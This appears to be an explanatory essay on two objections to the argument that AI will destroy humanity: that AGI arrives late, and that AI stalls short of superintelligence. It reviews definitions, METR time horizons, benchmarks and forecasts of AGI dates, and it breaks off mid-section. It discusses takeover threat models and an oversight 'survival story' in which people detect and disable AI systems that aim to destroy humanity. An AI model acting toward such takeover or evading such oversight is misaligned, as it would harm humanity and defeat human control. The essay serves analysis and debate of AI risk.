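# Two Ways the AI Doom Argument Could Fail: AGI Comes Late, or AI Stalls Short of Superintelligence

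## The argument and the two steps that could fail

The doom argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) will become extremely powerful and, if it does, will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Debate about it spread well beyond specialists after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of that debate concerns what goals a very powerful AI would have and whether people could keep control of it. Two objections address the earlier claim that AI will become extremely powerful. The objection from late arrival is that AI as capable as a human is decades away or further. The objection from a stall is that AI will stop improving at or near the human level. Someone who accepts either objection can doubt the conclusion, at least for now, without deciding what goals an AI would have.

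The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, put the argument in two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call AI "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, whatever its level of intelligence. They count humanity as failing to survive if everyone dies, if the population shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own future. Humanity still survives, in their sense, if AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. Their time frame is a few thousand years, which makes it harder for the late arrival of AGI to defeat the argument.

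The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who expects humanity to survive AI has to reject one of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways of doing so into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. On their account, the barriers have to rule out both an AI that would do this of its own accord and one that a terrorist group could use to do it. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would produce AI that powerful. In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In oversight, some extremely powerful systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. The two plateau stories make the first premise false, while alignment and oversight make the second false. Any one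 of the four is enough for humanity to survive, so they estimate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each fails.

They sorted stories of survival, rather than stories of disaster as most writers on the subject do, so that skeptics would have to offer a story of their own. Disaster stories are speculative, so a skeptic who only has to find fault with one usually can. A skeptic who has to explain how humanity survives may end up with a story that is just as speculative. It is fair to ask for that explanation from skeptics who rely on late arrival or the stall, since both are predictions about technology. But it would be unfair to make a skeptic pick one story, because a person can think each of the four is fairly unlikely and still expect at least one to come true.

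Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leave the first premise whole. It is easier to examine as two claims:

- AI will reach AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system about as able as a median human at most cognitive tasks.
- AGI will lead on to superintelligence, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks.

Late arrival is an objection to the claim about AGI. A person who expects a stall can agree that AGI is coming next year, because they dispute only the claim about superintelligence. This split blurs the difference between "extremely powerful" and "superintelligent". The three philosophers think millions of merely human-level AIs might be dangerous enough, so a stall could rule out superintelligence without refuting their first premise.

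Both objections also fall outside many standard statements of the danger. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, supposes that people build superhuman AI and then argues for existential risk in three steps. The steps are that such systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and that a population of such systems with bad goals could take control of the future from humans. Late arrival and the stall challenge the initial supposition rather than any of the three steps.

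### Never, not for decades, and not beyond human level

People who doubt that AI will become extremely powerful often slide between three claims that have different consequences.

| Claim | Does AGI arrive? | Does superintelligence arrive? | Is the first premise false over a few thousand years? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | No | No | Yes |
| Not for decades | Yes, late | Left open | No, unless something else stops AI later |
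| Not beyond human level | Yes, perhaps soon | No | Only if human-level AI cannot destroy humanity |

The slide happens because one piece of evidence can seem to support all three. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider two arguments for a technical plateau. The first is that enlarging today's language models will not let them plan, so AGI needs a fundamentally new design. The second is that developers lack enough human-written data to train further generations of models. They reply that these points may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. This seems right, because to get from "current methods will run out" to "never", a skeptic has to add that nobody will find a better method in thousands of years, and neither argument gives a reason to believe that.

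The claim that AGI will come late still matters to anyone asking whether AI threatens people alive today or whether governments should act this decade, even though it leaves the first premise true in the long run. The answers to both questions could depend on whether AGI is five years away or sixty.

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström distinguishes a permanent halt in AI progress from a delay. He names three ways to avoid catastrophe: a technical obstacle that halts progress before AI can overpower humanity, an alignment problem that turns out easier than expected, and an effective moratorium. He then imagines an obstacle that only postpones superintelligence until 2070, while researchers use the extra decades to work out how to give AI safe goals. He classes this as a mixture of the technical obstacle and alignment, because the delay alone would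 not have prevented catastrophe. On a permanent halt, he observes that exponential growth eventually levels off into something like an S-curve, but he sees no strong reason to expect AI progress to do so soon.

Whether AI stalls is a separate question from when AGI arrives. AI could reach AGI in 2027 and stall there, or reach AGI in 2090 and superintelligence a year later. A stall refutes the claim that AGI leads to superintelligence only if it lasts. If AI stayed near the human level for thirty years and then started improving again, the prediction of a stall would be right for those thirty years, but superintelligence would only be delayed.

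### What counts as AGI and as superintelligence

The definitions above come from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. It uses "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, meaning one that matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so the researchers expect the first AGI, which will add the breadth those models lack, to be superhuman at many tasks on the day it appears.

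Their bar for superintelligence ("ASI" in their usage) is far higher. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues describe groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A superintelligence would reliably beat such groups on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Programs that excel in only one domain, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go, therefore do not qualify. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010. The definition needs some such limit because humans could otherwise match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task.

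That leaves a wide gap between the two definitions. A system as good as a human expert in every field would be well past AGI and still short of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues place all these systems on one continuous scale, based on a formal measure of intelligence called the Legg-Hutter score. The score is an agent's average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. They use it as a guide to thinking and set no numerical thresholds on it. So "at or near human level" covers a range of the scale, and a stall at the level of a median office worker would lead to a very different world than a stall at the level of the best scientist in each field.

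They also list four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AGI systems working together, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI research, which then produces AI that is better at that research. AI could follow several of these routes at once. A lasting stall would therefore require all four to fail, so predicting one is a stronger claim than saying that any particular method is near its limit.

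How near AGI looks depends heavily on the definition, as arguments over one model showed in autumn 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

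On a loose definition, AGI arrived before Brockman and Huang said it had. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who argues that AGI came with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He defines AGI by generality rather than level of ability, so the early language models qualify even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator doesn't, because its superhuman ability is narrow. On that definition, the claim that AGI will come late is already false. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI before companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Astra is far from meeting that standard, and a bigger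 model trained on more text would be further from it.

The DeepMind definition falls between these, and the evidence on whether Astra meets it is mixed. The AGI Society cites results from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system enters unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and must discover the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human baseline. The testers warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. One test of quick learning also covers only a small part of "most cognitive tasks", and Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement among researchers that the present approach is not enough for human-level AGI without additions. Because definitions of AGI differ, two people can agree on what Astra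 can do and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

### Where the two objections sit among the others

*Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments*, a post by the user Odd anon on the forum LessWrong, sorts dozens of reasons for not worrying about superintelligence under five nicknames for the people who hold them. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence is not coming. "How-skeptics" think it could come but could not take over the world, and "Why-skeptics" think it would not want to. "Solvabilists" expect people to solve the safety problem in time. "Anthropociders" would welcome an AI takeover.

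Late arrival and the stall both belong with the Fizzlers, though Odd anon lists them separately. Late arrival matches the "When-skeptics", who think superintelligence is very far off, for instance because training data is running out or because today's methods will peak and force researchers to start on a different approach. Odd anon puts the stall among the reasons for thinking superintelligence impossible, as the view that intelligence has a fundamental ceiling at about the human level. This is a little too narrow, because other obstacles could also cause a stall, such as research costs that rise faster than anyone can pay. Other Fizzlers have different reasons, such as the belief that civilization will collapse first.

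The stall view also resembles a view held by some How-skeptics, that human intelligence already covers most of what intelligence can achieve. Someone who holds this second view can accept that machines will become much smarter than people but deny that the extra intelligence would let them do much more. In practice, people combine such views. Odd anon gives the example of someone who expects a ceiling fairly close to the human level and also doubts that a somewhat smarter AI could seize power, so neither belief has to defeat the doom argument alone.

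Odd anon cites a 2022 poll of 97 AI researchers in which 22% said AGI would never happen and another 34% said nobody would develop it within fifty years. The poll is small and predates most of the progress now under dispute, so it is poor evidence about when AGI will come. But it does show that a single figure for "skeptics" would have combined two groups who disagree about whether AGI is possible at all.

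### How current models are made

Both objections rest partly on how developers build AI today. The leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Developers train these networks instead of writing the rules they follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, explains that the training procedure feeds a network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

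Training a language model begins with pretraining. Developers gather a very large collection of text, most of it by human writers, and train the model to predict each next piece, usually a word or part of a word, from the pieces before it. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, its penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when that probability was one half and about 4.6 when it was one in a hundred. Lowering the average penalty over trillions of pieces requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, because a model cannot predict the end of a sentence about chemistry well without knowing some chemistry. Throughout pretraining, the model learns to predict what a person wrote, including what that person got wrong.

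Developers then adjust the pretrained model in several rounds. Some rounds use examples of instructions with good responses. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. In a programming exercise, for example, the model writes many programs, a computer tests each one, and the procedure changes the weights to make the steps behind the passing programs more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct program first. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later rounds have started to match and overtake pretraining in computing power used.

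A model's performance can keep improving after training ends through test-time compute, the computation it uses while working on a problem. For example, it may write out many intermediate steps before answering, or produce several answers and select one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to test-time compute and to the rounds of training after pretraining, whereas earlier gains came largely from using larger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Evidence that pretraining is running into limits is therefore weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole is stalling than it would have been in 2023.

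A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can look things up, use other software and keep a record of its work in the text it is processing, but what it figures out doesn't change its weights unless its developers train it again.

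## What present AI systems still lack

The fixed weights of a trained model head a list of things that present AI systems lack. Skeptics use that list to argue for late arrival, in three claims:

1. AGI needs certain abilities, such as learning on the job.
2. Present methods do not supply them.
3. Finding methods that do will take decades.

Nearly all the published evidence concerns present methods. A gap in today's models shows little about how long the gap will last, so a skeptic must also argue that closing it will take a long time. AGI may also not need the missing ability, because the definition above is based on performance on cognitive tasks, and a system that does those tasks differently from people still qualifies.

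### Learning on the job

Language models with fixed weights lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. A new bookkeeper learns within weeks which clients send their receipts late, and remembers it without being retrained. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave this gap as his main reason for doubt in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their own failures, and less because of raw intelligence. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further on Patel's podcast that September. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people write and get no signal in ordinary use about whether they were right, so AI needs a new design that learns as it acts.

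The nonprofit METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. METR removes most of that context from its own tests to be fair to both the AI agents and the people it compares them with. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task in its tests as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. METR's time horizons, the best-known measure of AI progress, therefore provide little evidence of how well AI systems can use such context.

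It is unclear how far a model can make up for fixed weights by keeping notes. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on keeping its earlier reasoning, so a written record can produce much of what looks like learning, at least within one unfamiliar game. Over years in a job, the notes may grow too long for the model to read at once. Some skills are also hard to write down. Developers can retrain a model on the accumulated notes every few months, but people learn faster than that, and the lessons from a single customer may not be worth a training run.

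In the same essay, Patel still gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job in any white-collar work as easily as a person does.

### Learning from few examples

A child has heard or read perhaps a hundred million words by the early teens, while developers train frontier models on trillions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, drew on this kind of contrast to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The paper came with a set of puzzles, ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is a later, interactive version.

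Astra usually needed fewer actions than people on ARC-AGI-3, so it is hard to argue that models cannot learn from few examples. A defender of Chollet's view can answer that Astra needed an enormous training run before it could learn new games so quickly, so the whole process is still far less efficient than a child's learning.

AI models do learn inefficiently from data, but this matters less for AGI than it seems to. A developer pays for the training run once and can then run as many copies of the model as its computers allow. The inefficiency is a problem where training data is scarce, as with a rare disease or one company's undocumented practices. In those cases it becomes the same problem as difficulty learning on the job.

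### Physical skill

No robot can yet do a plumber's work in an unfamiliar house, partly because training data is scarce. Language models learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of grips, forces and movements, so developers have to create one using robots, video and simulations.

AGI as defined here covers only cognitive tasks, so a system can qualify without being able to do physical work such as plumbing. Genewein and colleagues exclude predictions about robotics from their scope. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI on a definition that also leaves out physical work. His standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He notes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only part of the work.

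Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that text carries too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that a system trained mostly on text therefore can't plan or reason well. If he is right, such systems should also struggle with any cognitive task that takes a long chain of planned steps, which METR has tested directly.

### Reliability over long tasks

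An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without an error only 37% of the time. This compounding of errors is the usual reason for expecting AI to fail at long tasks. METR's time horizon is the standard measure of how long a task an AI can handle.

METR begins by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

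P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the predicted chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task in human working time. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts. Those two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of around half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The half minute is only a rough extrapolation, but it illustrates how far a model with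 a two-hour horizon was from one that an employer could safely leave alone for two hours.

Randomly accumulating errors do not explain METR's results for GPT-5 well. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If its failures on tasks near its horizon had been bad luck, nearly all of those tasks would have shown a mixture of successes and failures, since six coin tosses come out the same only about 3% of the time. Much of its unreliability therefore came from particular things it could not do, which more careful checking would probably not have fixed. Developers can fix such gaps one at a time through training, though nobody knows how many there are.

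The horizon has grown quickly. When METR (2026) presented a larger set of tasks in January, it put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Recent growth is faster, with Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Faisal also says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from GPT-5's horizon to forty hours takes about four doublings, and GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra were released thirteen months apart.

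The length of the time horizon at any moment is less certain than its growth rate. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

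Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth since GPT-5, which took place at horizons well above that range.

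A more serious problem is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

Internal data from AI companies suggest that the drop is very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models available on September 1, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes.

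The ratios need some care because Naam's benchmark figures are converted from another index rather than measured directly by METR. Agents may also lack context that work inside a company draws on, and some of that work may have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. But OpenAI's own results at lower reliability support the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They completed 79% of the jobs checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for running trained models. On this evidence, OpenAI's 50% horizon for real research is a few hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

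In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that people still direct the system, set priorities, and judge which results to pursue. The two accounts are compatible if much of the difficulty in research lies in defining the task and noticing when it has gone wrong.

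### Broader benchmarks and real jobs

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark has one level of difficulty, then finds the levels that best fit the models' scores. Epoch can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if nobody ran them on the same tests. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

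Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top place in October, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Epoch's November 11 issue reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same.

The index ranks models against each other, and no score on it marks human level, so it can show that progress continues but not how much remains before AGI. It also inherits the faults of the benchmarks behind it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists three: designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what AI could previously do instead of on human performance, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

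Hong and colleagues therefore gave six models eleven tasks from their own regular work at Epoch, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models that now lead the index and four others, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

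This is better evidence about office work than any benchmark score, because the models had to find context and use tools as an employee would. But eleven tasks from one small organization can't represent "most cognitive tasks". The standard is also high. AGI only has to match the median human, who probably wouldn't meet Epoch's standard for a research article either.

METR's latest evaluation also includes tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff, who scored them, found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

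In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By September, its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at verifiable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

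Few skeptics listed judgment among the abilities AI lacked, but it may now be the most important one missing. It is also the hardest to measure, because the grader must have good judgment.

### Whether slow adoption delays AGI

A person can expect AI to gain all of these abilities soon and still expect its effects to come slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI a transformative technology but argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not rule out very large effects.

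Kapoor and colleagues reject two opposing attitudes. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle to its use. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. People who want to preserve the present system tend to stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

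Slow adoption does not directly delay AGI. AGI is a level of ability, and a system could reach it in a data center before hospitals had adopted earlier models. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Slow adoption could delay AGI indirectly, because customers' payments help fund the next models and because developers can best learn what a particular workplace requires by seeing AI used there. No one knows how large that effect would be.

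They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Because this claim is about AI's abilities, it would support a late arrival of AGI even if every organization adopted AI tomorrow. Whether the chasm lasts depends on what models can learn from trial and feedback when success is hard to check.

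### What followed earlier announcements of a barrier

People who expect AGI soon often reply to all this from the record: skeptics have announced barriers before, and AI got past them.

GPT-5 disappointed many users when it was released in August 2025, and the commentator Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Two weeks later, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (Newport, 2025) suggested that AI might not improve much for a while. Newport argued that enlarging pretraining had brought diminishing returns after GPT-4, and that companies had turned to the later rounds of training, which he compared to souping up a car they had already built. He expected this to improve results on particular tasks but not to produce more large leaps.

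Within about fifteen months, the best score on Epoch's index was 24 points above GPT-5's, and METR's time horizon had grown from about two hours to about a week. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast of a plateau was therefore wrong, but Newport's account of the mechanism has held up better. The largest gains since then, including the mathematical results of 2026, came in areas where a computer can check the answer, and the models still fall short in much of the work where it can't.

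Chollet's original ARC puzzles, released in 2019, are an older example. For five years language models did so badly on them that many people took the puzzles as proof that the models lacked some ability. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December OpenAI's o3, which used far more test-time compute and had trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 75.7% under the contest's cost limit. The organizers have since released two harder versions, and Astra's results on the latest, ARC-AGI-3, suggest that models will take less than five years to do well on it.

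Long-range planning in games has improved in the same way, but faster. In Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which early choices can make a player lose much later, the best models struggled to win at all in spring 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that six months later, the best models were winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. This counts against the view that models trained mostly on text can't plan.

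Optimists have made wrong predictions too. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, had models reaching 85% on a standard programming test by the end of August 2025. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that with days left in the month, the best score was 75%. Predictions about self-driving cars were further off. Several companies promised them for around 2020, but it took years longer to get from impressive demonstrations to a service that could handle unusual situations on real roads. Kapoor and colleagues now describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

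The barriers that AI overcame fastest involved tasks with results that a computer can score, such as ARC puzzles, Slay the Spire and most of METR's tasks. Developers could measure their progress and train models to improve the score. There is no such score for learning a job over several years or choosing a good research question. Driving partly resembles these harder cases, because the rare situations that matter most have the least data. The record of past barriers is also a biased sample, because people remember the barriers that AI has overcome better than those that remain.

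For these reasons, the speed at which AI learned to solve ARC is a poor guide to when it will learn on the job or show good judgment. But that record is evidence against assuming that something will take decades just because present methods cannot do it. A skeptic who predicts a delay of decades needs a reason why researchers will not find the missing method sooner, with far more money and computing power than they had when ARC looked out of reach. The present gaps do not provide that reason, but a slowdown in the growth of money, chips and data that has driven progress so far could be one.

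## How soon AGI is forecast, and whether the growth behind AI can continue

Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive in four main ways. They extend a trend in what AI can do, model the inputs that produce better AI, survey experts, or combine many people's predictions on a public platform. The newest forecasts range from 2027 to after 2050. The earliest ones depend on continued growth in spending, chip production and research, so someone who expects AGI to come late can challenge them by questioning whether that growth will continue.

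### How forecasters arrive at a date

To extend a trend, a forecaster picks a measure of AI's ability, guesses what value corresponds to the milestone, and works out when the trend will reach it. METR's time horizon was the usual measure, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons for relying on it less. The first is that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an AI that can take over all programming, or whether any finite horizon would. The second is that people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upward, and the forecast date depends heavily on this.

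The three forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would fire all its human programmers to keep. In the simplest version of the method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today and *U* at the milestone, and the doubling time is *d*, then

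wait = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. Present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, a result METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the automated coder by only a year, so the starting value matters much less than the assumption that the doubling will continue.

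Some forecasts model the inputs to AI progress. The AI Futures Model estimates how fast effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) will grow, how capability rises with it, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Such a model can allow for a slowdown in building data centers, which a straight-line extrapolation can't. But it also has many more parameters, and the modelers set several of them by judgment.

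Surveys of AI researchers reach more people, though most of these researchers have no particular skill at forecasting. On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can assign probabilities to possible dates and revise them at any time, and the platform combines the answers. Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car. In 2020, the median forecast was that this was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, the median date was around 2031.

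### The latest dates

The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) between April 20 and May 11. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

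The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the median expert put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall even-odds date is later, roughly the late 2050s. That is when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which gives an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

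The AI Futures Project now expects much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of these forecasters, had given the superhuman AI researcher even odds of arriving before 2029.

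The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several forecasting methods. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027, and an exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report gave mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up gave a median of February 2027.

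Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a speed-up in AI research is evidence about automating AI research, but only weak evidence about how soon AI will match experts in other fields. Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's researchers put their uplift at 12. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. This figure understates the total uplift from AI, since GPT-5.2 is itself useful, but that does not seem enough to explain such a large gap.

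Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 gave the lack of continual learning as his main reason for doubt, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best humans without AI | Probably in 2027 |
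| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |
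| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 50% by 2116 |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

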